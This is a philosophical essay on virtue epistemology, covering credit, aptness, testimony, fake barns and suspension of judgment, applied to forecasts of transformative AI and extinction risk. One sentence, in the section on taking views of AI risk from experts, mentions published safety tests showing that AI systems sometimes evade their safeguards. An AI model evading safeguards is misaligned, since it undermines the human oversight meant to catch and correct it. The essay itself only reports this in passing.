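According to Bernecker, two objections convinced Greco that he needed a different account: Lackey's and one about instruments. When a driver learns her speed from a speedometer, the instrument seems more salient than anything she does. In 2003 Greco required ability to be the most important part of the explanation, which rules out as knowledge much of what we learn from other people and from instruments. In 2010 he required it only to be an important part, which counts many Gettier cases as knowledge. He came to think that no requirement between these two would work.

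In *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology*, Greco (2012) kept the claim that knowledge is success from ability but changed what "from" means. The ability must now contribute to the truth of the belief "in a way that would regularly serve relevant informational needs", and how much it contributes no longer matters. Greco draws here on the philosopher Edward Craig, who argued that people use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants.

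A farmer looking for lost sheep couldn't rely on a man who finds them by mistaking dogs for sheep, so the man in the field doesn't know there is a sheep there. By the same standard, the archer gets no credit for the hit, because an archery team couldn't rely on pairs of gusts that cancel out. But visitors to a city regularly find their way by asking residents, so Morris knows the way. With this standard, Greco no longer has to decide whether Morris or the passer-by contributed more.

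Bernecker thinks Greco could have kept his earlier view by asking whether the person's ability explains their success better than coincidence does. The passer-by's knowledge isn't a coincidence, so it wouldn't then compete with Morris's ability as an explanation. However, Lackey points out that Morris was lucky to pick someone who knew the city so well. Whether his success was a coincidence seems to depend on how many other passers-by could have helped him, so Bernecker also needs to know how reliable it is to ask for directions in Chicago.

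Greco went further in 2018, when, according to Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio's *The Cake Theory of Credit*, he described knowledge from testimony as a joint achievement of a speaker and a hearer who intend to do something together. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio object that people can depend on help they don't know about. For example, a parent secretly blocks websites that spread conspiracy theories about the origin of Covid-19, and the child then learns the truth from the remaining sites. The child knows it, although she and her parent never intended to do anything together.

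### Taking a view of AI risk from others

Most people who have a view about the risk from AI took at least part of it from someone else. Suppose an expert tells a civil servant that the chance of extinction from AI this century is about 3%, she believes it, and the figure is right. She deserves credit at most for choosing the right expert, because the estimate itself was the expert's work.

Lackey agrees that choosing a source well can earn someone some credit for the resulting true beliefs, as when a person researches a doctor's background and consults her because of her outstanding credentials. But if the civil servant believed the first expert she met, she is in a worse position than Morris, because almost any adult near the station could have pointed him to the tower. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert's estimate of the risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's, so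 at least one of those figures is badly wrong. Believing whichever expert one happens to meet isn't a dependable way to get the right answer, and on Greco's 2012 account she wouldn't know the risk even if her figure was right.

To do better, she would need to be able to tell well-informed sources from confident but mistaken ones, which Morris cannot do. A patient choosing a doctor can check medical licences and how earlier patients fared. A doctorate in machine learning is evidence of competence at machine learning, but much weaker evidence of competence at estimating the chance of extinction. So the civil servant can't avoid the problem of attributing competence by deferring to someone else, because she has to attribute a competence to that person.

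She may still deserve credit for part of her view. Lackey describes someone who can see that a bird is a hawk but needs an expert to tell her it's a Harris's hawk. Similarly, the civil servant might work out from published safety tests that AI systems sometimes evade their safeguards, and take only the 3% figure from the expert. If she is right about the safeguards, that success is largely her own, although she relied on other people's tests.

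Riggs distinguishes credit as praise from credit as attributability, and both kinds could apply to her. We might praise her for deferring when she knew little about the subject, but this wouldn't make the estimate's accuracy attributable to her.

### The Cake Theory

Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio argue that much of this debate rests on a mistaken view they call the Cake Theory. On this view, responsibility for a success is divided like a cake, with one slice for the person's competence and the rest for other people, the surroundings and luck. The bigger the slice for competence, the more credit the person deserves, and they deserve credit outright only if that slice is big enough. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio accept that credit comes in degrees, but they think the size of the slice is the wrong thing to measure.

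In one example, Aino has promised to meet a friend at Shibuya station in Tokyo. She can't make sense of the metro maps, so she leaves plenty of time and asks more than ten people for help over ninety minutes. She arrives on time. The people who helped her contributed a great deal, but she deserves as much credit for keeping her promise as if she had found her own way with a map.

This example is convincing because if one person had sent her the wrong way, she would have had time to ask another. By the same reasoning, a forecaster doesn't lose credit just because she used other people's data or had a colleague check her work.

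Another of their examples is less convincing. Olos finds a man with methanol poisoning, which ethanol can treat. He gives the man all the alcohol in his flask, but knows it isn't enough and runs for help. Ounas, who knows nothing about Olos, then does the same. Neither finds help, but the two doses together cure the man. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio think that Ounas deserves full credit for curing him, and that she would deserve just as much if Olos had given him the alcohol by mistake, thinking it was water.

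Ounas certainly deserves full praise for what she did. But her dose was too small to cure him, and both of them were lucky that someone else had already given him another dose. Riggs's distinction between praise and attributability is useful here, because the example seems to show only that luck doesn't reduce the praise she deserves.

Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio make a similar argument against Sosa's more recent view that a person deserves full credit only if they couldn't easily have lost their competence while still making the attempt. Halti throws a lifebuoy to a drowning child. In damp air her depth perception fails about half the time, and she can't tell when it has failed. It works this time, and the child survives. They say that she deserves as much credit as a rescuer with perfect eyesight, and that seems right. But if she had only judged how far away the child was, it would be hard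 to say that she knew the distance, even if she got it right, because her depth perception was as likely to fail as to work. Her unreliable eyesight therefore seems to matter when we assess her judgment, though not when we praise her for the rescue. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio reply to this sort of objection that it would be disappointing to separate moral responsibility from other kinds completely. That may be so, but the two kinds could have something in common without depending on all the same facts.

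They are right, though, that the size of the slice can't be what matters. They suggest that a person deserves credit when there is a robust connection between the dispositions used and the success, so that the success isn't a fluke. Aino has such a connection, but the archer in the wind doesn't. It is less clear whether Ounas has one, since she would have failed if Olos hadn't come by first. This suggestion is close to Greco's 2012 view, because both make credit depend on whether the person succeeded in a dependable way. One success isn't enough to establish that, so we also need to know how the person would have done if things had gone a little differently.

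### Judgments whose truth nobody knows

On all these accounts, we start with a success and ask what explains it. A false judgment therefore can't be apt, however good the reasoning behind it. So when nobody knows whether a judgment is true, nobody can yet say that it is apt. It may still be apt, as an archer's shot may have hit a target that nobody has checked.

Learning the outcome isn't always enough to tell whether a prediction was true because of the forecaster's competence. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will cause a major power cut before 2030, because she expects grid operators to hand control to software that misreads its sensors. The power cut happens in 2029, but the cause is a criminal who used AI to break into the grid, which she had never considered. Her prediction was accurate, and perhaps adroit, but it wasn't apt. An observer who knew only that she had predicted a power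 cut and that one had happened would wrongly credit her success to her competence.

The closest thing to an apt judgment for probabilities is a set of forecasts that scores well because of the forecaster's competence. A set can also score well by luck, for example if one unforeseeable event settles most of the questions in the forecaster's favour. If none of the questions has resolved, the set has no score to attribute to competence or luck.

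That leaves adroitness, which doesn't depend on the outcome. An experienced archery coach can see that a release was good before the arrow lands. But she knows what a good release looks like because she has seen where such arrows usually go. It is much harder to say what a good long-range forecast about AI looks like without similar experience of how such forecasts turn out.

It is easier to show that a forecast isn't adroit than to show that it is. Someone who got their answer by tossing a coin, or who gave three mutually exclusive dates probabilities that add up to 130%, wasn't exercising a competence to forecast. But probabilities that add up to 100% don't establish competence, since an astrologer's can do the same. A forecast is adroit only if the forecaster exercised a competence in making it, so calling it adroit requires grounds for thinking that she has one.

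## Which conditions count as suitable, and who decides

Some forecasters predict well while trends continue but badly when something interrupts those trends. Whether they are competent depends on which conditions count as suitable. Sosa and Greco both define competence relative to conditions, so each has to explain how people select those conditions. Sosa appeals to the standards of the activity, and Greco to the purposes for which people need informants.

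### The standards of an activity

Sosa told Marshall that some activities have their own standards of acceptable risk and others don't. Doodling has no such standard, but a tennis player who is barely ahead can play too recklessly by hitting every ball as hard and flat as possible. Even if he enjoys scandalising the crowd, those shots are too risky for someone trying to win the match. Hunting with a bow has no rulebook, yet Sosa expects knowledgeable observers to agree on whether many shots are too risky. For example, a hunter with one arrow left shouldn't shoot it at a distant animal when closer ones are likely to appear.

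Besides these standards for when an attempt is worth making, Sosa needs a standard for which conditions are normal, because a success manifests a competence only in normal conditions. Hazlett (2015), in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations*, reads him as appealing to convention. Suppose a fragile glass hits the floor and shatters, but only because somebody zaps it at the moment of impact. The shattering doesn't manifest the glass's fragility, because the zapping is abnormal. On Hazlett's reading, it is abnormal by an unspoken convention, much like those of etiquette. Similarly, nobody has written a complete list of the conditions a competent driver should be able to handle, but most people would agree that it includes rain and excludes hurricanes.

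Sosa suggested to Marshall that the standard for everyday knowledge comes from evolved human nature. People rely on what they remember long after forgetting the evidence for it, and they rely on strangers for directions, so they need stored beliefs to meet a minimum level of reliability. Scientists, doctors and lawyers have further standards for expert judgments. A forecast of transformative AI is presumably an expert judgment too, but machine-learning researchers, economists and historians of technology have different standards, and it isn't obvious whose should apply.

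Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, separates an ability from the way people pick it out. A community's practical interests determine which environments it treats as favourable, but the ability belongs to the person, who keeps it in other environments, just as a glass wrapped in polystyrene is still fragile. This avoids the worry that competence is too easy to come by if convention selects the conditions. If drivers voted to count only dry roads as normal, people would call many bad drivers competent, but the vote wouldn't change what anyone can do on a wet road.

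### What people need informants for

*In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (Kelp 2011) explains that, for Greco, the kind of ability in question and the interests of whoever is deciding what to do determine the conditions and environment in which a person has to be reliable. Greco thinks the standards for reliability can't vary wildly, because people with different purposes share information. If the standards were very low, much of what people called knowledge would be useless to everyone else.

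Pino (2025), in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, quotes a fuller definition of ability that Greco gave in 2020. Besides conditions and an environment, it includes a suitable range of propositions and a suitable degree of reliability. Someone has to specify all four before the definition applies to a particular forecaster.

An investor and a minister might count different conditions as suitable. An investor deciding whether to buy shares in chip makers needs a forecaster who is right slightly more often than the market in ordinary years. A minister preparing for an AI emergency needs one who does well in the unusual years that the investor can ignore. The same forecaster could have the ability the investor needs without having the one the minister needs.

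Pino worries that this leads to too many abilities. If a basketball player scores just as the lights go out, Greco's account explains her luck by denying that she has an ability to score in the dark. Pino agrees that she was lucky, but objects to positing a separate ability for every setting. Some of this detail seems useful for forecasting, since "good at forecasting" is too broad to help either the investor or the minister.

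### Fake-barn country

In a well-known example Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn. His eyesight is good and so is the light. But he doesn't know that the other "barns" in the area are only façades, any of which he would have mistaken for a barn. Many people feel that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, even though he is right.

Whether Henry counts as a good judge of barns depends on how much of the countryside we include. Suppose his field contains twenty things that look like barns, nineteen of them façades, and the rest of the county contains 980 more, all real barns. If he calls all twenty things in the field barns, he is right about one of them. If he calls everything that looks like a barn in the whole county a barn, he is right 981 times in 1,000.

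It is also hard to say where the environment should end. Gómez Alonso describes Goldie, who walks into a pitch-dark room in which every object is gold and picks one up. She couldn't have gone wrong in that room, but she could easily have walked into one of many similar rooms without gold. Calling her success lucky for this reason means counting the other rooms as part of her environment. Gómez Alonso points out that without a principled limit, the environment could expand indefinitely.

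Sosa told Marshall that Henry arguably does know, at the basic level. Henry is looking at a real barn, close by, in good light, so he has the skill, shape and situation he needs, and his belief is apt. He lacks a higher grade of knowledge that Sosa calls "knowing full well", which also requires a competent assessment of one's own position. Henry assumes that appearances match reality, and here they do, but only by accident. Sosa (2010) explains in *Replies to My Critics* that people trust their eyes unless something seems wrong. This is a competent way to assess one's position only where there would usually be a sign of trouble, and façades give none.

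Greco denies that Henry has the relevant ability. Kelp reports that Greco contrasts Henry with Archie, an archer who happens to choose the only target on the range without a hidden force field that repels arrows. Duncan Pritchard devised the comparison to show that success through ability isn't enough for knowledge, because Archie deserves full credit for his hit and Henry still doesn't know. Greco replies that the sabotaged targets don't matter to our interest in archery, but the façades do matter to our interest in knowledge, because a good informant about barns has to be able to cope with misleading appearances nearby.

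Kelp rejects both treatments. He objects to Sosa's with the example of Gina, a diamond expert who picks the one real stone out of a handful of fakes that only a laboratory could detect. If she knew it was real, she would be entitled to tell a buyer so, but telling the buyer seems very unwise. Against Greco, he argues that our purposes vary while the intuition about Henry stays the same. Henry's ability to recognise barns partly explains why he is reliable whenever he faces a real one. For the purpose of giving that explanation, he has the ability, yet he still doesn't seem to know. Greco could reply that when we talk about knowledge, we are again interested in good informants, but Kelp thinks this reply relies on controversial claims about what the concept of knowledge is for.

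García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, argues that the example is ambiguous about which visual ability people grant or deny Henry. This seems right, since Henry can tell barns from houses but not from façades.

Kelp's solution depends on the kind of success involved. If an amateur runner wins because his stronger rivals all drop out, his win is a fluke but his finishing time isn't. Winning a race depends by its nature on the other runners, whereas running the distance in a certain time doesn't. Kelp thinks recognising a barn is like winning, because it involves telling barns apart from the other things around.

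Kelp's comparison is useful for thinking about AI. To recognise a technology that will transform society, a forecaster has to tell it apart from technologies that looked just as promising and then stalled. If many such technologies have stalled, a forecaster who was right about AI may just have been lucky. The problem of the field and the county remains, because somebody has to decide whether airships and supersonic airliners are similar enough to AI to count as façades.

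### The stadium lights

Sosa changed his account of suitable conditions in his 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*. Greco's review of the book illustrates the change with a fielder who catches a ball in a floodlit stadium. The fielder needs to pay attention to how tired he is and how far away the ball is. He also needs the lights to be on, but he needn't think about them. Even if they had been about to fail without his knowing, he would still deserve full credit for the catch.

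Sosa calls the working lights a background condition, one that must hold for the person's skill, shape or situation to be in place. He calls the fielder's attitude to them a default assumption. The fielder may assume that the lights will stay on unless he has some sign that they won't. He doesn't need to know that the background conditions hold, and it doesn't matter if they could easily have failed.

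In Pino's version, three equally good basketball players each score from the three-point line. Nothing threatens the lights during Anna's shot. During Bonny's, an electrical fault could shut the lights off at any moment. The lights go out just as Cindy shoots. On Sosa's account, Anna and Bonny deserve the same credit, and Cindy was lucky.

Sosa uses default assumptions to answer sceptics who say that we know nothing because we might be dreaming or living in a simulation. He thinks they make the same mistake as someone who credits the catch to luck because the lights might have failed. He imagines aliens who toss a coin to decide whether to put humanity into a simulation, and leave us alone because of how it lands. He thinks we would still know everything we knew before.

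Sosa tests this further with the example of Simone, a fighter pilot. Her instructors often put her in a flight simulator without telling her, and she can't tell it from a real cockpit. Today she is flying a real mission and believes that she is. Sosa now holds that she knows this, and even knows it full well, because her competences for flying and for assessing her own position are both in place. According to Gómez Alonso, Sosa used an earlier version of the example in *Judgment and Agency* to explain why the pilot lacked knowledge. By the new reasoning, Henry could presumably know full well that he is looking at a barn.

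Sosa adds another grade, secure knowledge, to explain why people hesitate to say that Simone "really" knows. Secure knowledge requires the person's competences to be securely in place. Simone lacks it because she could easily have been in the simulator, whereas a pilot whose instructors never used a simulator would have it.

Security matters more when choosing an adviser than when giving credit for a past success. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates from the falling price of computing power and correctly predicts next year's AI systems, but only a last-minute agreement prevents a war that would have cut off the supply of chips. She may deserve as much credit as she would have without the threat of war. But a minister deciding whether to rely on her method the following year needs to know how easily it could have failed.

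Greco objects that default assumptions don't clearly explain anything virtue epistemologists couldn't already explain. He distinguishes allowing people to rely on such assumptions from requiring them to do so. Virtue epistemologists have always allowed that a person can know something without knowing that the background conditions hold, and without those conditions holding securely. This is enough for Sosa to answer the sceptic. In Simone's case, he also needs to distinguish conditions that hold from conditions that hold securely, but the case doesn't require her to assume anything. Greco leaves open whether the requirement has other benefits.

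His objection seems right. A toddler who catches a ball for the first time deserves some credit, even if she made no assumptions about the lighting. Sosa could reply that she assumed the lighting was adequate simply by not worrying about it, but then requiring an assumption adds very little.

### Which success rate?

The choice of environment is related to the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. Someone who sees a maple tree through a window and believes it is a maple is using his eyes, looking through glass and identifying a tree by its leaves. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and reliabilists need to say which rate determines whether the belief is justified. Sosa and Greco face the same problem, because whether a person is reliable at a task can depend on how the task is described.

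Suppose a forecaster has answered 200 yes-or-no questions about technology, fifty of which asked whether an AI system would reach some score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance. Count her as right when the answer she thought likelier turned out to be correct. Her record looks like this:

| Kind of question | Resolved | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | 50 | 40 | 80% |
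| All technology, including AI benchmarks | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Technology other than AI benchmarks | 150 | 70 | 47% |
| First-of-a-kind social change | 0 | – | – |

She now judges that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. People could describe this judgment correctly in different ways and disagree about her success rate. An admirer could call it a judgment about AI and give her 80%. A critic could call it a judgment about technology and give her 55%, or 47% if the benchmarks are left out. A sceptic could call it a judgment about first-of-a-kind social change and say that she has no success rate.

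Always choosing the narrowest description won't help. The narrowest category contains only this judgment, so her success rate in it will be 100% if she is right and 0% if she is wrong, and nobody could use that rate to decide whether to believe her. Counting her successes across close possible worlds, as Greco does, would give a more informative rate, but nobody could look it up.

*Against Mixed Epistemology* (2015) traces the disagreement about cases like Henry's to the fact that attributions of reliability are sensitive to context. Judgments about the forecaster's reliability are too, and Greco's appeal to purposes helps narrow the options. A minister wants to know how far to rely on this particular judgment, which rules out arbitrary categories such as questions the forecaster answered on a Tuesday. That purpose also counts against using the 80% figure on its own. To judge when AI will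 transform society, the forecaster has to predict what AI systems will be able to do, how quickly businesses will adopt them and how governments will respond, and her benchmark record bears directly only on the first of these.

So none of the rates in the table is a success rate for the whole judgment. The minister needs the forecaster's success rate on questions that make similar demands, and the forecaster has no such record. Pino thinks Greco's detailed conditions address the generality problem, and they do help specify which rate the minister needs, but the data needed to calculate it are still missing.

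### Does an unmapped domain have suitable conditions?

Someone might argue that the domain is unmapped because nobody has lived through the arrival of transformative AI, and that a forecaster therefore can't be in suitable conditions for judging it. "Unmapped" could mean that nothing determines which conditions are suitable, that suitable conditions exist but nobody knows what they are, or merely that forecasters haven't agreed on any.

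If nothing determined which conditions were suitable, nobody could have the competence. This is a much stronger conclusion than saying that nobody is entitled to attribute it. Hazlett's reading of Sosa allows for that conclusion, because a community may have no conventions about a kind of judgment it has just begun to make. But some people could presumably have thrown a ball through a hoop from twenty feet before anyone invented basketball. The rules of the game gave people a reason to single out an ability that already existed.

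On Greco's account, a purpose is enough to determine which conditions are suitable, and governments already have one. A minister who must decide this year whether to restrict AI development needs an informant who judges well on the evidence available this year. This standard is vague, but it rules out some people, such as a forecaster who would be accurate only if AI companies showed her their secret plans. So the minister's purpose does seem to determine which conditions are suitable, though perhaps imprecisely.

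More plausibly, nobody knows which conditions are suitable. A magnetic compass points almost exactly north in some seas and many degrees away from it in others. Before navigators had charted the difference, a captain in a favourable sea could steer well by compass without knowing that the sea was favourable. Forecasters who extrapolate from trends in computing power may likewise be working in conditions where that method succeeds. If so, they could have a competence that nobody is yet entitled to attribute to them.

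Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, holds that before answering a question, a person must assess their skill, shape and situation for that question, and suspend judgment if they aren't likely enough to get it right. The assessment may be quick and subconscious, but it has to be competent. A captain who has never heard that compasses vary can't competently assess whether the sea is favourable, so their ignorance matters to how they should judge even if the sea is favourable.

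The claim that forecasters haven't agreed on suitable conditions is the easiest to accept. Some start from how often past inventions transformed the economy, while others extrapolate from recent AI progress, and they disagree about when each method works. This matters on Sosa's account because he relies on agreement among knowledgeable observers when an activity has no rulebook. But disagreement doesn't show that there are no suitable conditions. In the 1840s, many doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that they should disinfect their hands before delivering babies, but unwashed hands were unsuitable whatever the doctors thought. Semmelweis could count deaths before and after his doctors started washing, whereas forecasters of transformative AI have nothing comparable to count.

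### Can default assumptions fill the gap?

A forecaster may have less reason than a fielder to assume that conditions are suitable. The fielder can reasonably assume that the lights will stay on because there is a settled practice of playing under them. People have played under floodlights for decades and know that they rarely fail. Somebody else is responsible for maintaining them, and if they go out, everyone will notice immediately.

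A forecaster who extrapolates from recent AI progress might assume that no war will interrupt the supply of chips and that no government will halt the largest training runs. Nobody has decades of experience showing that she can safely ignore these possibilities, and they bear directly on her forecast, since a war or a ban could delay transformative AI by years. Leaving them out is more like a fielder ignoring the wind, which affects where the ball lands, than ignoring the chance that the lights will fail.

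Sosa's explanation of the barn case gives another reason for caution. Default trust is competent only where there would usually be a sign if something were wrong. If a long-range forecasting method stopped working today, its users might not find out for ten years.

Default assumptions therefore seem to depend on a settled practice, or at least on reliable warning signs. A forecaster can take some of these assumptions from practices that are already settled. For example, she can assume her spreadsheet adds correctly, because people have used spreadsheets long enough to know when to distrust them.

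When she can't take an assumption from someone else, she can make it an explicit condition of her forecast. If she gives a 60% chance of transformative AI within ten years provided that no government halts the largest training runs, she doesn't have to assume anything about what governments will do. But this only partly answers the minister's question, because someone still has to judge how likely a halt is.

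## Judging whether one is competent to judge

Before giving a forecast, a forecaster has to decide whether she is in a position to give one. Sosa thinks that people can make this decision well or badly, and that the best kind of knowledge requires making it well.

### Diana's choice of shots

Sosa's example is Diana, a huntress who chooses her own targets. An archer in a competition has to shoot at a set target when her turn comes, so spectators can assess only how well she shoots. Suppose Diana shoots at a distant animal in poor light and a strong wind, and hits it through superb archery. Sosa told Marshall that such a shot may be apt but is still inferior, because she chose it badly. He presumably has in mind conditions that make a hit unlikely but still allow it to result from her skill, unlike the two gusts in the case of the archer at the target.

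An attempt is fully apt if it is apt and the person's own competent assessment that they would succeed aptly guided them to it. For a fully apt shot, Diana therefore needs both the first-order competence to hit what she aims at and the second-order competence to tell which shots she would hit. A fully apt judgment is what Sosa calls knowing full well.

Diana also has to use her assessment. If she can tell that an animal is within her range but tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot, the assessment plays no part in the shot. Buhr and colleagues infer that an assessment made after the attempt comes too late. They imagine a basketball player who scores with a risky shot he hadn't thought about and works out the next day that it was his best option. Even excellent reasoning can't improve a shot he has already taken. The same goes for a forecaster who explains, after the event, why she was well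 placed to predict it.

### Guesses and judgments

A quiz-show contestant who has no idea of the answer still tries to get it right, because she wants the prize. In his review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), Greco contrasts her with another of Sosa's examples, a cancer specialist who aims to get a diagnosis right through her expertise. For Sosa, a guess and a judgment both aim at truth, but a judgment also aims to reach it through competence. So if both women are right by luck, the contestant succeeds fully, but the specialist fails at part of what she was trying to do.

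Two people might each say that transformative AI will arrive before 2035, one in an office sweepstake and the other when giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. Nobody minds if the person in the sweepstake is not competent to predict this, but the committee will assume that its witness is claiming to be.

*A Simpler Model of Judgment* objects that Sosa asks too much of people. On his view, anyone who judges that it is raining must be aiming at aptness, a concept that few people outside philosophy have. Sosa sometimes suggests that the aim is implicit, but even an implicit aim seems to require some understanding of aptness. The paper proposes instead that a judgment aims only at a correct answer. It agrees with Sosa that a police chief can fault a detective for naming the murderer before he has enough evidence. But people make some judgments without choosing to, and someone who has chosen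 to make an attempt may then aim only at success. Greco also doubts that ordinary knowledge typically involves aiming at aptness.

This objection is persuasive for beliefs about rain. It matters less for forecasts of transformative AI, because forecasters choose whether to publish them, and critics can fault that choice whichever account of judgment is right.

### When to answer and when to suspend

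Sosa's rule is to affirm an answer if and only if the affirmation would be apt, and otherwise to suspend judgment. He finds a similar idea in Descartes, who held that someone who judges without perceiving the truth clearly enough is at fault even if he happens to be right.

Nobody could follow this rule to the letter, because a false affirmation can't be apt and people don't know in advance which of their answers are false. In practice, Sosa wants people to answer when they would succeed reliably enough. Suppose a forecaster faces 100 yes-or-no questions. On fifty of them she would be right 90% of the time, and on the other fifty she would do no better than a coin. If she can tell which are which, she could adopt any of these policies:

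| Policy | Questions answered | Expected right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Answer all fifty of her good questions | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Answer only ten of her good questions | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Answering everything is reckless and makes her less reliable. Answering only ten questions is too cautious, because she is exactly as reliable as if she had answered all fifty but passes up forty that she would have answered well. Sosa counts both as breaking the rule, since competence includes breadth as well as reliability.

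People easily mistake excessive caution for rigour. Simion (2024), in *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance*, describes typical cases of resistance to evidence as ones where people suspend judgement on claims that the evidence supports well. A commentator who still declined to say whether AI systems can write working software would never be wrong, but would be ignoring a great deal of evidence.

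Sosa treats suspending judgment as an intention neither to affirm nor to deny, which is proper only if it responds to the risk of being wrong. He distinguishes this from still thinking, when someone also does neither but may not yet have decided whether to suspend. Suspension can be settled, which ends the inquiry, or provisional, which postpones the answer. A forecaster who concludes that nobody can tell when transformative AI will arrive has reached a settled suspension, while one who wants to see next year's results first is suspending provisionally. Settled suspension needs stronger grounds because it implies that waiting for more evidence wouldn't help.

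Bernecker and Rosa (2025) argue in *On the accuracy and aptness of suspension* that Sosa makes it both too easy and too hard to suspend accurately and aptly. Accurate suspension does look easy on Sosa's account. A man who knows nothing about computer chips might decline on a whim to predict a shortage, and he would be suspending where an affirmation wouldn't have been apt.

*Knowledge, justification, belief, and suspension*, Littlejohn's contribution to a 2021 symposium on *Epistemic Explanations*, gives an example that suggests how Sosa's rule might also be too demanding. Five friends each vividly recall an event from their past. They then learn that somebody has given three of them a drug that badly distorts memory. The two who weren't drugged may still know what happened, because their memories work well. But each friend has only a 40% chance of being one of those two, and Littlejohn thinks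 all five should suspend judgment. Read literally, Sosa's rule requires the two with working memories to affirm, since their affirmations would be apt.

Littlejohn concludes that a person can know something without being justified in believing it, because justification depends on how likely she is to be in a position to know. Many philosophers will find that hard to accept, but the advice to suspend judgment seems right, because people can only judge their own competence by the evidence they have about it. Like the two lucky friends, some forecasters of transformative AI may be competent but not yet entitled to rely on their competence.

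### Standards of acceptable risk

How reliable someone must be to count as competent depends on the domain's standards of acceptable risk, and Sosa expects knowledgeable observers to agree on those standards. Surgery has very demanding standards, while a quiz show has none.

The only risk that matters here is the risk of failing at the attempt itself. Diana's shot might feed her starving family, or it might be a murder, but Sosa thinks neither affects how good it is as a hunting shot. By the same reasoning, a forecaster is no more or less competent to judge a question about AI because lives depend on the answer. The stakes can still affect which questions she should take up and how long she should work on them. Sosa assigns those decisions to a separate subject he calls intellectual ethics.

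Littlejohn uses exams to illustrate how much depends on the standard. Suppose a right answer earns *x* points, a wrong answer loses *y*, and a blank scores nothing. A candidate whose chance of being right is *p* should answer if she expects to gain by it, which means that

*px* > (1 − *p*)*y*, or *p* > *y*/(*x* + *y*).

If a wrong answer loses four times as many marks as a right one earns, the candidate should answer only when she is more than 80% likely to be right. If wrong answers lose no marks, she should guess at every question she can't answer. Littlejohn worries that knowing what counts as success doesn't tell the candidate what *x* and *y* are, so somebody still has to choose the marking scheme.

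Surgeons have seen enough operations go wrong to share a sense of which are too risky. People who forecast transformative AI have no such history. They would probably agree that naming the exact month in which it will arrive is reckless, and that refusing to say whether next year's best model will outperform this year's is too cautious. But they don't agree about the questions that matter most to governments. Some have written hundreds of pages of argument to estimate the probability of extinction from AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates should not be used in policy at all.

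Sosa thinks that in a domain without standards, the person making the attempt decides how much risk to accept. His rule then doesn't settle whether a forecaster who would be right 60% of the time should answer, though it still applies when her chance of being right is too low for any sensible standard. She could fall back on the standard for everyday knowledge, which is roughly that others can rely on what she tells them. If she sets her own standard, she should tell people what it is. A minister who knows that she answers whenever she thinks she is at least 60% likely to be right can decide whether that is good enough.

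### The lost swimmer

Sometimes a person has to choose even if he can only guess. Sosa's lost swimmer will drown if he stays where he is, so he must pick a direction, and Sosa calls even his blind guess minimally competent.

Buhr and colleagues think Sosa can deal with the case without a weaker grade of aptness. They assess the swimmer's actions separately. His swimming and his decision to try for the shore were apt, but his choice of direction was sheer luck. They take this approach from Sosa's discussion of Simone and her flight simulator. How well she did depends on whether she was trying to hit any target or a real enemy.

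Their description seems better than Sosa's. Suppose land lies in 36 of 360 directions, and 360 equally strong swimmers each set off in a different one. Thirty-six will reach land, but they chose their directions no more competently than the 324 who drown.

The swimmer has an excellent reason to swim north rather than tread water, but he has no reason to believe that land lies to the north and only has to suppose that it does. A minister deciding whether to restrict AI development is in a similar position, because doing nothing is also a choice and she may have to act on some estimate of the risk. Her need for a figure doesn't make anybody competent to provide one. An adviser who tells her 3% because she needs a figure should add that it is a guess, which gives her more reason to prefer policies that she can reverse. If she mistakes it for a competent estimate, she may stop looking for better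 evidence, much as a swimmer who thought he knew where land was might ignore seabirds flying the other way.

### Suspending on the answer while giving a probability

A forecaster who suspends judgment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe might still offer a probability. Sosa's account allows this because the judgments it concerns are all-or-nothing affirmations, which he distinguishes from confidence above some threshold. A person can decline to answer yes or no while being much more confident in one answer than the other.

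Littlejohn discusses a similar case, in which someone has a ticket in a large, fair lottery. She can be almost certain that it lost, but many philosophers think she doesn't know it lost if she is going only by the odds. Littlejohn thinks that if she is certain she doesn't know, she should suspend judgment. It would be very strange for her to believe that her ticket lost and also that she doesn't know whether it did. The median expert in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk from AI at 3%, could also suspend judgment. If all she has to go on is the odds, she can put the chance of avoiding extinction at 97% without asserting that humanity will avoid it.

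Other philosophers would say that 97% is high enough for belief. If a true belief is a success of some kind, then a belief that is almost certain to be true looks better than no belief, even if it is sure to be inapt. Littlejohn would prefer to rank inapt belief below suspension, but he admits that he doesn't know how to defend that ranking against them using Sosa's principles. A minister doesn't need this question resolved, because she can already see from the 97% how confident the expert is.

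Littlejohn also thinks that people can use probabilities when they assess themselves. A person can decide whether to judge or suspend judgment based on how confident she is that the conditions for aptness hold. She needn't form an outright belief that her judgment would be apt.

But a forecaster who gives a probability still has to assess her own competence, because she can say the chance is 3% whether or not she is competent to estimate it. If she would have said 0.3% or 30% just as readily, she should suspend judgment on the figure as well as on the yes-or-no question. Saying 50% isn't neutral either, because if she gave extinction by 2100 a 50% chance for lack of any idea, she would be putting the risk more than sixteen times as high as the median expert did.

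A version of Sosa's rule for probabilities might be that a forecaster should offer one only if her probabilities on such questions would be well calibrated and would separate likelier events from less likely ones. This applies to probabilities she recommends to others. She may need a private one to decide how much to save for retirement, just as the swimmer needs a direction, but she needn't present it as expert advice.

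### The regress of self-assessments

If a forecaster has to assess her competence before she answers, it seems that she should also assess her competence at making that assessment, and so on forever. Sosa replies, in a passage Buhr and colleagues quote from *Judgment and Agency*, that each further assessment might improve her standing a little, but the benefits shrink quickly and she soon reaches the limits of human ability. He thinks it is no flaw to stop there, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

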